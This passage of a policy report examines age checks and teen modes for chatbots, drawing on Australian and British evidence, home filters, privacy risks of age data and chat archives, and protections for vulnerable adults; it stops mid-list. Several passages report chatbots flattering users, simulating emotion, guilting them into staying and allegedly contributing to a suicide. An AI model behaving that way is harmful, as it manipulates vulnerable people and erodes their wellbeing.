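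Search data don't show how old people are or whether they visited the sites they searched for, but the results resemble Ofcom's. In both countries, the well-known sites obeyed the law and lost visitors, and people moved to sites that did not obey. This is a problem for regulators because sites can gain visitors by ignoring the law. Ofcom found that most services could manage the direct cost of age checks, but that many pornography sites had lost advertising revenue along with their visitors.

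### Has anyone measured less harm?

The Australian evaluation found no significant change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or wellbeing after three months. When asked how the rule had affected them, 65% of the children reported no effect, 20% a negative effect and 12% a positive effect.

These results do not refute the idea that social media harms children, because so few children stopped using it. If losing every account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a policy, the average for the whole group would rise by only about 0.04, because just 13% of the children lost all their accounts. The smallest change in an average score that eSafety reported as statistically significant was 0.09, so a rise of 0.04 would probably have gone unnoticed.

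It is also unclear how much benefit to expect. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 365 Australian children in the weeks before the rule began. Those who had used social media, and those who had started younger, reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But having an account explained less than 2% of the variation in anxiety, and anxious children may be more drawn to social media. A quarter of the children who used social media intended to stop completely once the rule began, but eSafety's figures suggest that far fewer did.

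Platform use can affect wellbeing through exposure to bullying, self-harm content and similar harms, but the three-month survey did not cover that exposure. eSafety planned to examine it in the six-month survey. In Britain, Ofcom measured time spent on websites in seconds and had to infer from that whether a child had seen anything.

### What carries over to chatbots

Australia's experience suggests that a chatbot law could fail before the accuracy of age checks matters. If the law requires only "reasonable steps", a regulator has to find out how many accounts the provider has checked and how many attempts each user gets. It also has to decide whether age prediction like ChatGPT's is enough. Ofcom does not list age prediction among the methods that can be highly effective. It has "serious doubts" about some versions that social media platforms use, which may have missed large numbers of children.

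A rule that covers only accounts would be weaker for chatbots than for social media. A child without an Instagram account can see some posts but cannot publish or message friends. A chatbot that works without a login can hold a full conversation, as all five did in the Irvine tests. Closing a teenager's account might leave most of the risk in place while removing the safeguards that depend on the account, such as the parental link and alerts.

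The choice of precedent matters most for predicting whether users will move to other services. Teenagers stay on Snapchat because their friends are there, so they have a strong reason to get round a restriction and little reason to move to an unknown service. People can use a chatbot without having friends on the same service, so if one refuses a request, they can try another within a minute, much as Ofcom's 14-year-old went from site to site. Pornography is the closer comparison here, and it suggests that strict rules that only the big providers obey would send some teenagers to smaller ones with weaker protections or none.

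Companion chatbots fit neither precedent well. A teenager who has talked to the same character for months may be more attached to it than to any website, because another service would not have that character or its memory of their conversations. That teenager might work hard to keep access to it. Lawmakers worry most about this kind of user, but losing the companion suddenly could itself be distressing. Neither the Australian surveys nor the pornography studies can show how such teenagers would react.

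A teen mode leaves most of the product usable, so most teenagers have less reason to get round it than to get round a ban. However, a teenager who wants sexual roleplay has the same motive as a visitor to a pornography site. The evasion rates in Australia and Britain therefore probably overstate how often teenagers would evade teen modes in general, but they may be about right for the features that a teen mode removes. They are more directly relevant to a ban like Character.AI's, and it would be useful to know where that company's teenage users went.

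There is no clear sign that Australian children replaced social media with chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the Newcastle study, 23% to 40% of teenagers, depending on age, said they were spending less time with AI companions since the rule began, while 8% to 12% said they were spending more. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the children still had social media and so had little to replace. The pattern in the Newcastle study also appeared among teenagers aged 16 and over, whom the rule does not cover, so something other than the rule probably caused it.

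Parents could lose track of chatbot use even more easily than Australian parents lost track of social media use, because a private conversation is harder for other people to notice than a public profile.

Measuring harm would be harder still. At the weekly rate of suicidal planning or intent that OpenAI reported, a sample the size of eSafety's, 800 children, would include about one affected child, too few to show whether a law had halved the rate. Providers could measure exposure far more directly, since they hold the conversations and can count how often minors receive dangerous replies or don't get a crisis referral when they need one. But providers can't observe teenagers who switch to another chatbot, so researchers would need to follow the same children across services, as Ofcom did with pornography sites, preferably starting before the law takes effect.

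## How well did earlier filters and parental controls work?

Australia's age limit and the pornography laws put the duty on companies, while an older approach leaves the decision to households. A parent turns on a filter or links a child's account to their own, and no adult has to prove their age. Most of the research on this approach predates chatbots and concerns sexual material on websites. It suggests home filters prevented a modest amount of exposure at best, and most families never switched them on.

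### Did teenagers with filters see less?

Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute published two papers on how well internet filters work. The earlier one, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), used interviews from 2015 with 515 British 12- to 15-year-olds and a parent of each. About 14% of the children reported at least one upsetting experience online in the previous year. Those whose parents used a broadband provider's filter were no less likely to report one, whether or not they knew how to switch the filter off.

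That was a harsh test of filters, because the seven experiences on the list included being impersonated, cheated out of money and contacted by a stranger, which a website filter can hardly prevent. Only 2% of the teenagers, about ten people, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable, so the study had too few cases to show much about the material filters are meant to block.

The second paper, Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), reports two surveys that asked directly about sexual images.

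| | Europe, 2010 | Britain, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of child and parent | 13,176 | 1,004 |
| Children's ages | 11 to 16 | 14 and 15 |
| Parents who used a filter | 23% | 49% |
| Saw sexual images, no filter at home | 23% in a year | 39% in six months |
| Saw sexual images, filter at home | 16% in a year | 39% in six months |

In the European data, the gap before rounding is 6.7 percentage points, which means 15 households would need a filter to spare one teenager (1 ÷ 0.067). For specific kinds of content, the number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent sex. Przybylski and Nash had decided that anything above ten was too many to matter in practice. That is a strict standard for something a family can leave running for free, although filters have other drawbacks.

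Even the figure of 15 households is probably too favourable to filters. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and only 8% of 11-year-olds saw sexual material, compared with 35% of 16-year-olds. If the sample had equal numbers of children at each age from 11 to 16, these age differences would make exposure about 3 percentage points lower among children with filters, even if the filters had no effect. Subtracting those 3 points from the observed gap would raise the figure to more than 25 households.

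The British survey was a stricter test because Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. They found no protection and called the evidence conclusive. The survey rules out the 10-point reduction they were looking for, but with about 940 usable answers, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points either way, so a small benefit like the one in the European data remains possible.

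About 14% of British teenagers with a filter at home had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% of those without. Filters are unlikely to have caused this. The UK government's *Parental Media Literacy* lists a bad experience online among the events that prompt parents to turn on controls, so some families probably installed a filter because their child had already had one. This would make filters look less effective than they are, whereas the age pattern makes them look more effective. Przybylski and Nash recommend randomised trials, which would remove both biases.

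### Missed material and wrongly blocked sites

Teenagers' skill at getting round filters does not seem to explain the weak results. In Ofcom's 2015 research, a quarter of parents thought their child could get past the home network's filter. Yet only one in ten 12- to 15-year-olds said they knew how to disable a filter, and 1% admitted using a proxy site or VPN, according to ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). Some children will have under-reported this, but teenagers can also avoid the home filter more easily by using mobile data or a friend's phone.

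*Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025) reports on a January 2025 survey of 1,001 American parents who use filters, commissioned by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours age verification. Of these parents, 17% knew of their child coming across pornography by accident while a filter was on, and 18% said the child could turn the filter off or get round it. Only 69% had a filter on every device the child could reasonably use, yet 93% were very or somewhat confident that filters worked.

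The survey records what parents believe, and some of their answers are odd. Parents said 16% of 4- to 6-year-olds could bypass a filter, a slightly higher share than for 10- to 12-year-olds. According to Tutor's summary, 48% of parents admit that filters block obscene content "rarely or only some of the time", but in the detailed results most of that 48% answered "most of the time".

Parents also reported that filters block too much. About 65% said theirs over-blocked information on drugs and alcohol, 56% medical information and 53% material on healthy relationships. Teenagers may well ask a chatbot about these subjects, and a provider that makes its teen mode too cautious could over-block them too.

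Complaints from website owners are a poor measure of overblocking, because owners must first discover that their site is blocked. In 2014 BT, one of Britain's main internet providers, had received eight requests to review a blocked site and found that six needed recategorising, according to Recombu, a technology site. No provider offered owners a direct way to check for a block, and because the companies did not share their lists, an owner had to approach each one separately (Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’*).

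### Britain's natural experiment with defaults

Under a 2013 deal with the government, Britain's four largest internet providers had to ask new customers whether they wanted a filter covering every device on the home connection. The figures below come from Ofcom, as reported by Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters* and by ISPreview. Open Rights Group campaigns against such filters.

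| Provider | New customers with a filter, 2014 | All customers with a filter, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |

Many of these homes had no children, and Ofcom did not count them separately, so surveys of parents better show how many families used the filters. UKCCIS (2016), a government-backed child safety council, reported that use among parents of 5- to 15-year-olds rose from 21% in 2014 to 26% in 2015 and 31% in 2016. ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveals UK Attitudes Toward Network Level Filtering by ISPs* (2017) reported 37% for 2017. Even after the providers had put the choice to almost every customer, only 57% of these parents had heard of the filters.

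Sky's figure is so high because Sky changed the default. When it emailed existing customers to ask whether they wanted the filter, fewer than 5% engaged. In 2015 it told those who had not chosen that it would switch the filter on unless they declined, and about 70% kept it, according to Sky (2015). The 70% includes people who kept only the protection against malicious sites. According to Sky's December 2015 announcement, 62% kept some form of parental control.

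The filter had not changed. Inertia explains the result better than customers taking an active interest, which is how Sky described it. The consumer site Choose reported that only 1% of those who kept the stricter controls went into the settings to tighten them.

Not every default works this well. BT also gave the filter to new customers who clicked straight through the setup screens, but only 5% of new customers ended up with one. At TalkTalk, uptake rose from 20% to 36% after the company ticked the box in advance. People who have to answer a setup question can easily refuse a filter they don't want. Sky's default applied to everyone who ignored its message, and most people ignore messages from their internet provider. At Virgin Media, visiting engineers often skipped the question to finish the installation sooner.

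How much protection a default filter adds depends on how well the filter works, as well as how many homes use it. If a default raised use from 6% to 62% in 1,000 homes with one teenager each, 560 more homes would have a filter. If it takes 15 filters to keep one teenager from seeing sexual images in a year, about 37 fewer teenagers would see them. If it takes 25, the number would be about 22, and based on the British results it might be zero.

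### Which families use optional tools?

Optional controls tend to reach families where an adult is already paying attention. The UK government's research found that parents' use of controls depends partly on their confidence with technology, and that parents of older children rely more on talking to them. In the European survey, filter use fell from 29% at age 11 to 15% at age 16, while exposure rose with age. Filters are therefore least common among the teenagers most likely to need them, and in homes that use them, they may add little to what parents were already doing.

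Some parents choose not to use filters. About half of British parents who did not use one said they preferred talking to their child or other methods, and four in ten trusted the child to be sensible. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents’ Exposure* summarises research with parents in Australia, Britain and the United States, which found that a main reason for not using filters was the belief that young people could easily bypass them.

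Estimates of how many families use parental controls vary widely. Trusted Future (2026) cites a Family Online Safety Institute survey in which 87% of American parents used some kind of parental control. But Buffone and Froehlig, in *Shaping Youth Safety Legislation*, report that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat have a parent using the platform's monitoring tools. Buffone has worked on youth safety at Meta, and Froehlig at TikTok.

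Both figures could be right. A parent who once set a screen-time limit on a tablet counts towards the 87%, while the 1% covers only supervision that a parent has set up on one particular app. A teenager may use a dozen apps, and few parents will do this for each one. Controls are also less common on computers. In the same survey, their use was 46% for desktops and 43% for laptops, so the parent of the 15-year-old at the family laptop was not unusual in leaving them off.

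Platforms hold the best data on how many families use parental controls, but regulators cannot assume that data is accurate. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for failing to respond accurately to a formal request for information about its parental controls (Ofcom's *Protecting children*).

For chatbots, uptake matters most for emergency alerts, which OpenAI sends only to parents with a linked account. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million minors, about 15,000 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If 1% of minors had a linked parent, and crises were equally common among those minors, the provider could alert the parents of only 150. Uptake may well be higher for chatbots than for Discord or Snapchat, and providers could show whether it is by publishing the share of teenage accounts with a linked parent.

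### The case for leaving it to parents

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues for parental tools despite this record. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that families differ too much for a single rule. A feature that one child uses compulsively may help another, and parents can judge this better than legislatures can. ITIF therefore recommends that platforms give parents simple controls over time limits, privacy, content and how much the chatbot flatters the child.

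ITIF's other main objection is to checking every user's age. Such checks make adults disclose personal information so that minors can be identified, and some adults have no government ID. ITIF instead proposes a "child flag" that parents could turn on when setting up a device, or later. Every app or website offering age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users from that content. Adults without children would not have to do anything.

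In a survey of Americans reported by Fortune (2026), 55% said parental controls and monitoring tools, rather than laws, were the best way to keep minors safe online. But 90% of the same respondents wanted strict age verification on gambling sites, so most accept age checks on at least some sites.

The privacy argument is strong, and the record on filters does not weaken it. But that record is evidence against making the flag optional. The chatbot would treat every child whose parent does nothing as an adult, and most British broadband customers did nothing until Sky changed the default. ITIF itself warns that some teenagers have parents who do not have their best interests at heart, which is why it opposes requiring companies to collect chat logs for parents. Those teenagers need some protection that does not depend on a parent, and ITIF does support crisis protocols for conversations about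 suicide.

A protective default can also leave families a choice. Sky turned its filter on by default and let the account holder turn it off. Chatbot providers would find this harder to copy, because Sky's account holder was normally an adult with a password, while teenagers often have their own chatbot accounts. To keep teenagers from turning off the protection, the provider needs some way to tell which accounts are theirs.

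### Would an age set on the device do better?

A compulsory age question at setup, as in California's law, avoids several weaknesses of home filters. As Rescorla points out, a parent cannot skip it by doing nothing. The parent also answers once per device instead of once per app, and the answer still applies when the child leaves the home network. Because the provider adapts its replies, nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden sites.

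Some parents will still give a false age. The research group Internet Matters found that 26% of British parents had let their child bypass an age check and 17% had actively helped, according to AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*. AVPA represents companies that sell age checks, so it has an interest in showing that a typed birth date is not enough. It is unclear how far those percentages apply to phones. A parent who helps a child onto one game may not want every app to treat the child as an adult. But if the true age blocks one app that the whole class uses, the parent may give a false age for every app.

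Nobody yet knows how many parents will answer truthfully, or whether teenagers will then receive fewer harmful replies. Researchers could try to find out in California, where the question is compulsory only on phones set up from January 2027. They could compare teenagers whose families set up a phone shortly before the change with those whose families did so shortly after, and test how chatbots respond on each group's phones. They would need to account for Christmas, because children who get a phone as a present in December may differ from those who get one in January.

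## Who learns what, and can it be put to other uses?

When a parent enters a child's birth date on a new phone, the operating system has to store the date for years so that it can move the child from the "13 to 15" age bracket to "16 to 17" on the right day. In every other arrangement, someone also holds information about the user, from a single yes or no to a photographed passport or months of private conversation.

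| Party | What it learns | How long it needs this | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system maker | Birth date typed at setup | As long as the account exists | Birth dates linked to accounts |
| Developer of an ordinary app | Age range, sometimes more | Until the range changes | Which users are children |
| Chatbot provider | Messages, habits, predicted age, danger flags | As long as the user wants the history | Intimate conversations linked to a person |
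| Age-checking company | A face or document, often the service requesting the check | Until it has given an answer | Names, photographs and document numbers |
| Parent | Apps the child asks for (Texas), some crisis alerts | Varies | Usually one child's secrets |
| State | Little routinely, unless it runs the digital ID; more by court order | Set by law | Depends on what it has collected |

The third column shows what the job requires, but companies often keep more. Apthorpe, Frischmann and Shvartzshnaider point out in *Online Age Gating* that an age limit needs only one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one person among 340 million Americans takes 29 such answers, even if each one halves the number of candidates. Yet many commercial age checks are repurposed identity checks, which collect and keep more than a person's age.

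### How an age range gives away a birthday

Suppose a girl born on 9 May 2011 has a phone that sends California's age ranges to apps. Early in 2027, an app's developer knows only that she is between 13 and 15, which leaves about 1,100 possible birth dates. But the app requests her age range every day. On 8 May the phone sends "13 to 15", and on 9 May it sends "16 to 17". She must have just turned 16, so the developer can work out her exact birth date from the age ranges alone.

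Rescorla describes this leak on Educated Guesswork. It matters because a birth date comes close to identifying someone. People under 80 have about 29,000 possible birth dates, so in a town of 100,000 only three or four people share each one. An app can often work out the user's town from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

Asking less often hides the girl's birthday but leaves her age range out of date for longer. If the app asks only on 1 September each year, it treats her as under 16 for almost four months after she turns 16.

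| How often the app asks | Birth dates still possible after the range changes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 | Less than a day |
| Monthly | About 30 | About 15 days |
| Yearly | About 365 | About 6 months |

If apps requested users' ages once a year, about half of all 18-year-olds would be in teen mode at any given time. Alabama's yearly limit is a rule for developers, but Rescorla suggests that the operating system could enforce such a limit by refusing early requests, without relying on developers to comply. Even so, a company whose code runs inside a dozen apps could pool their answers and, if each app asked in a different month, narrow a user's birth date to about 30 days.

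Winecoff and Cooper add that even a broad age range helps distinguish one device from another when combined with other data. They would therefore require operating systems to send the age range only to apps with a legal duty to act on it. This would exclude calculator apps, which California's law covers.

Some bills would make developers collect much more than an age. Alaska's HB 46, which had not passed when Rescorla wrote, would require every developer to show parents how long a child uses its app. The developer of a calculator app, for example, would have to record each child's use. If the app reported every session to a server, the developer would also see the child's IP address and could use it to estimate where the child was.

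### What a provider can do with conversations it already has

A provider that stores someone's conversations learns little more from being told their age range. Provider-side controls add privacy risk by putting the messages to new uses, which sometimes include an employee reading them.

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, it said a small team of trained people would review a conversation before the company alerted a parent. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million minors, the danger classifier produced 13,500 correct alerts a week and about 100,000 false ones. If staff reviewed every alert, they would read about 113,000 teenagers' conversations a week, and 88% of those teenagers would have shown no sign of suicidal planning. A more accurate classifier would therefore protect privacy as well as safety.

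Some information may also go to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it could refer conversations to the police when its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The next month it said it would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager was at risk of imminent harm and it couldn't reach the parents. That could save a life, but a teenager who expects a call to the police may stop confiding in anyone. An alert to a parent can also make things worse if the parent is the source of the danger.

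### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Engineers and some intellectual property were going to Disney, so user data became the main asset left for creditors (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). The company held the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Long, emotional conversations are useful for training other chatbots to sound human and keep people engaged.

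Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that the sale included users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to flagged users, as well as the chats. Some people had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. If the company created the scores to find users in danger, a safety measure produced some of the most sensitive data in the sale.

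Character.AI's privacy policy had said the company did not sell personal information for money. In the autumn, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but the draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A bidder then signed a contract on 16 November. The deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be moved without asking users again, and the privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

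The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). They complained that users could not delete their data before the transfer and that the buyer could resell it. California's attorney general called the sale illegal under federal and state law.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. It denied that it was selling to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) explains that the new owner will keep the service running and that chats will move with it so users can still open them. Accounts and data belonging to under-18s will not move. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

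Excluding minors' chats is a substantial concession, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If Character.AI had mistaken 12% of minors for adults, the rate reported for ChatGPT, nearly 300,000 more minors would be registered as adults and their chats would go to the buyer. The true number could be higher, because the company's 2025 ban on open-ended chats for under-18s gave teenagers a reason to claim to be older. The announcement also leaves open whether the company will delete the minors' data it withholds. The exclusion does not cover adults who confided in a "therapist".

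The company ran out of money while holding an archive of conversations that someone else wanted, and no hacker was involved. If it had deleted old chats, it would have had fewer to sell. TechSpot notes that many other AI startups also hold large stores of conversations and are losing money.

### Copies of identity documents

A leaked photo of a passport can help a stranger impersonate its owner for years. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that attackers had compromised a contractor's customer-service system and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The attackers claimed to have many more, which Discord disputed.

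Users had sent in these documents to appeal against decisions about their age. A service can delete a face scan seconds after estimating an age, but it has to keep appeal documents until a person has reviewed them, so the images accumulate. Errors in age checks therefore create an additional privacy risk. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million accounts, the middle threshold put 4.5 million adults in teen mode. If one in ten of them appealed with a document, reviewers would receive 450,000 documents.

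Companies can also fail to delete documents as promised. In July 2025 a breach at Tea, an app on which women share information about men they date, exposed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and ID photographs that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea's privacy policy had said it would delete verification photographs, but the company said it had kept older ones to meet law-enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. Tea used the photographs to check that its users were women, but age checks collect the same kinds of image.

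Repeating a check makes deletion harder. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would keep minors off AI companions, would require providers to periodically re-verify users. EFF, the digital rights group, objects that companies would have to either keep people's identity data or collect it again each time. A face estimate or an anonymous certificate can verify age without a name, so EFF goes too far when it adds that any age check must identify people and record who they are. But a law that accepts any commercially reasonable check does not require those methods.

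### How a system acquires new uses

Function creep is the later use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. It tends to happen when a system was expensive to build but is cheap to extend. Because the system already exists, people who want a new use don't have to justify building it. If only a policy limits the system to its original purpose, they just need to get the policy changed.

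British internet filtering followed this course. In 2004 BT introduced Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed, noting that BT already had the technical means and had not suggested that the cost would be excessive. In 2014 the court extended blocking orders to online shops that sold counterfeit goods. There was a reasonable case for each extension, but the public had accepted the filter for a much narrower purpose.

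Singapore's Covid contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, shows that a government's promise to limit how it uses data may not hold. In June 2020 a minister said the government would use the data purely for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could obtain it under ordinary criminal procedure law, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder investigation. After public criticism, Parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, which still allowed more than the minister had promised.

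Apple and Google designed their contact-tracing system so that phones exchanged random codes and checked on the device whether their owners had been exposed. The police could not request a central list of who had met whom, because none existed. Officials who wanted such a list would have needed a different system, which is a much stronger barrier than a promise not to use the data for other purposes.

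### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading photos to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code and compare that code with a list supplied by child-safety organisations. Cryptography would hide the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then review the matching images and report confirmed cases to the American clearing house for such material.

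To guard against misuse, Apple would accept only codes supplied by at least two organisations in different countries, and it promised to refuse government demands to look for anything else. The cryptography limited how much Apple could see, but it did not control what the list of codes contained.

Fourteen security specialists, led by Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, criticised plans of this kind in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They argued that ordinary surveillance targets what people send or store elsewhere, while scanning on the device can reach everything a person keeps there. The owner cannot see what the software is looking for, because the list has to be secret. A government could demand that the company add political material to the list, and the company's main defence would be its own policy. Limiting the scan to photographs being uploaded to iCloud was also a policy, which a software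 update could change.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, its head of user privacy gave much the same reason as the critics, writing that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance. Because the system never launched, nobody can know whether governments would have forced Apple to extend it. The episode shows that Apple came to take the danger seriously, but it is not an example of function creep.

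Apple did launch another feature announced the same day, Communication Safety, which uses a classifier on a child's phone to detect nude images in messages, blur them and warn the child. Apple later extended it from Messages to AirDrop and video messages, made it the default for under-13s and offered adults an optional version. This expansion is much less worrying than extending a system that reports people to the authorities, because the classifier's results stay on the phone and Apple does not receive the images.

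A device-side filter that read chatbot conversations and reported what it found would carry the risks that *Bugs in Our Pockets* describes. California's age signal carries far less risk because it doesn't involve reading messages. It could still be used for advertising, profiling or identity checks, which Winecoff and Cooper list among the possible later uses of age data.

### The scientists' statement and the industry's reply

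By 2 March 2026, more than 370 security and privacy researchers had signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on age checks until there was solid evidence on their feasibility and impact, according to TechRadar's *The price to pay* (2026). The total soon passed 400. The signatories' main fear about data is that universal age checks would create an infrastructure prone to surveillance, profiling and central control. They also warn that governments will restrict VPNs to stop people from evading the checks, which would take away a security tool that many people need.

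AVPA, the trade association for age-checking companies, replied the next day that the scientists judge all age assurance by its worst designs, which are centralised and depend on identity documents (AVPA, 2026). It argues that they overlook designs with double anonymity. It also sees no need to ban VPNs.

AVPA is right that better designs exist, as the European Commission's app shows, but parts of its reply support the scientists' concern. It defends age prediction by saying that it generally uses data people have already given platforms for the service's main functions. Using that data to judge someone's age is a second purpose, which is how function creep starts. To deal with VPNs, AVPA recommends looking for unusual patterns in how and where people connect, which means more monitoring. It also recommends regular rechecks to stop people from sharing credentials, and these create the choice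 EFF describes between keeping identity data and collecting it again.

Whether the scientists' fears come true depends largely on what the law requires and what companies find profitable. Apthorpe and colleagues share the concerns about function creep and misuse, but attribute both to commercial incentives and weak privacy law rather than to anything inherent in age checks. They also criticise slippery-slope arguments for cutting off debate about who should decide and which designs would reduce the danger. That criticism is fair, but the incentives already exist and will apply to whatever companies build next.

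### Which safeguards can an outsider check?

Supporters of age assurance have called for independent testing and audits, strict limits on data, and a separation of roles between companies, in a letter quoted in Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech*. Outsiders can verify some of these safeguards much more easily than others.

Cryptography is the easiest to verify. If a company publishes its protocol and code, researchers can check for themselves what a proof reveals. Winecoff and Cooper want laws to require such methods wherever they are commercially feasible. But a zero-knowledge proof controls only what the user's device discloses, and the recipient may still keep a record. Alexis Hancock, EFF's director of engineering, gives Transformer the example of someone who proves they are under 18 one week and over 18 the next. A recipient that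 can link the two proofs learns roughly when that person's birthday is, as the app did by asking every day.

Purpose limits are harder to check. Utah's app store law, for instance, allows developers to use age data only for listed purposes, such as enforcing age restrictions and complying with the law. If a developer also used the data for advertising, it would do so on its own servers, which users and researchers cannot inspect. Misuse usually becomes known through a leak, a whistleblower or a lawsuit. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI retroactively repurposed users' data to fine-tune its language model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. If so, users had no practical way to notice.

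Nobody outside a company can confirm that it has deleted every copy of a piece of data. A model trained on deleted data may also retain some of the information, as Apthorpe and colleagues note. Courts can also override deletion rules. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until September.

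Regulation can encourage companies to keep too much personal data. The Australian trial found that some age-checking vendors were preparing to keep personal data in case regulators or the police asked for it, although no one had told them to. A provider can usually show that it checked an account by keeping the date, method and result of the check, without keeping a copy of the passport.

Auditors can check what outsiders cannot see, provided they have access to the company's systems and do not depend on the company for future business. Apthorpe and colleagues advise lawmakers and courts to assume the worst about services that refuse such access. A single inspection shows only how a company handled data at that time. In a more demanding audit, auditors could submit invented identity documents through the ordinary check and the appeals process, then return months later to search the company's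 and its contractors' systems for copies.

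## What protects vulnerable adults, whom an age check cannot find?

An adult who is planning suicide will pass any age check that works, and so will an adult who is in a psychotic episode, has dementia, or has stopped seeing friends in order to talk to a companion chatbot. Passing can even reduce their protection, because OpenAI removes ChatGPT's teen protections once users prove they are adults.

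American states have focused on children partly for legal reasons. JCOTS notes that a White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety. But adults are harmed too. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year, and a lawsuit reported in March 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.

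A law also cannot find vulnerable adults by regulating companion apps alone. JCOTS reports that, in a British government survey, only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI's 0.15% counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same figure for users who seem unusually attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for those who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users belong to more than one group.

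If those rates still held when OpenAI claimed a billion weekly users in September 2026, about 1.5 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. But the rates are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed.

The count doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people who already feel that way may turn to it for help. It also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year, because the same users may return every week. OpenAI did not break the count down by age. Transformer combined the count with a survey of teenagers' chatbot use to suggest that many teenagers discuss suicide with chatbots. That is plausible, but the rate among teenagers could be well above or below 0.15%.

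False alarms can also inflate the count. Suppose 0.10% of users show these signs, and a classifier catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and two in five of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false positives.

### What a provider can do for every user

For users of any age, ChatGPT shows crisis lines, suggests breaks in long sessions and moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures depend on the software detecting danger, which it sometimes fails to do. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when ChatGPT has let through content it should have blocked, it was usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity.

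A crisis line is of limited use to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, or who has come to prefer a chatbot to people. How the chatbot normally behaves matters more for them. JCOTS identifies several design features that may contribute to harm, including flattery, simulated emotion and replies that make users feel guilty about leaving. A provider can train a model to do less of all three, and can remove daily login streaks and other rewards for coming back.

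There is some evidence that a chatbot's flattery affects people outside the chat. JCOTS describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which those who talked to an uncritically affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions.

OpenAI reports large improvements from training of this kind. On difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the version of GPT-5 it released in October 2025 followed the company's rules 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. But the rules are OpenAI's own, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens a year later showed that the problem persisted.

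### A contact chosen in advance

Since May 2026, adults have also been able to choose someone for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or caregiver, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
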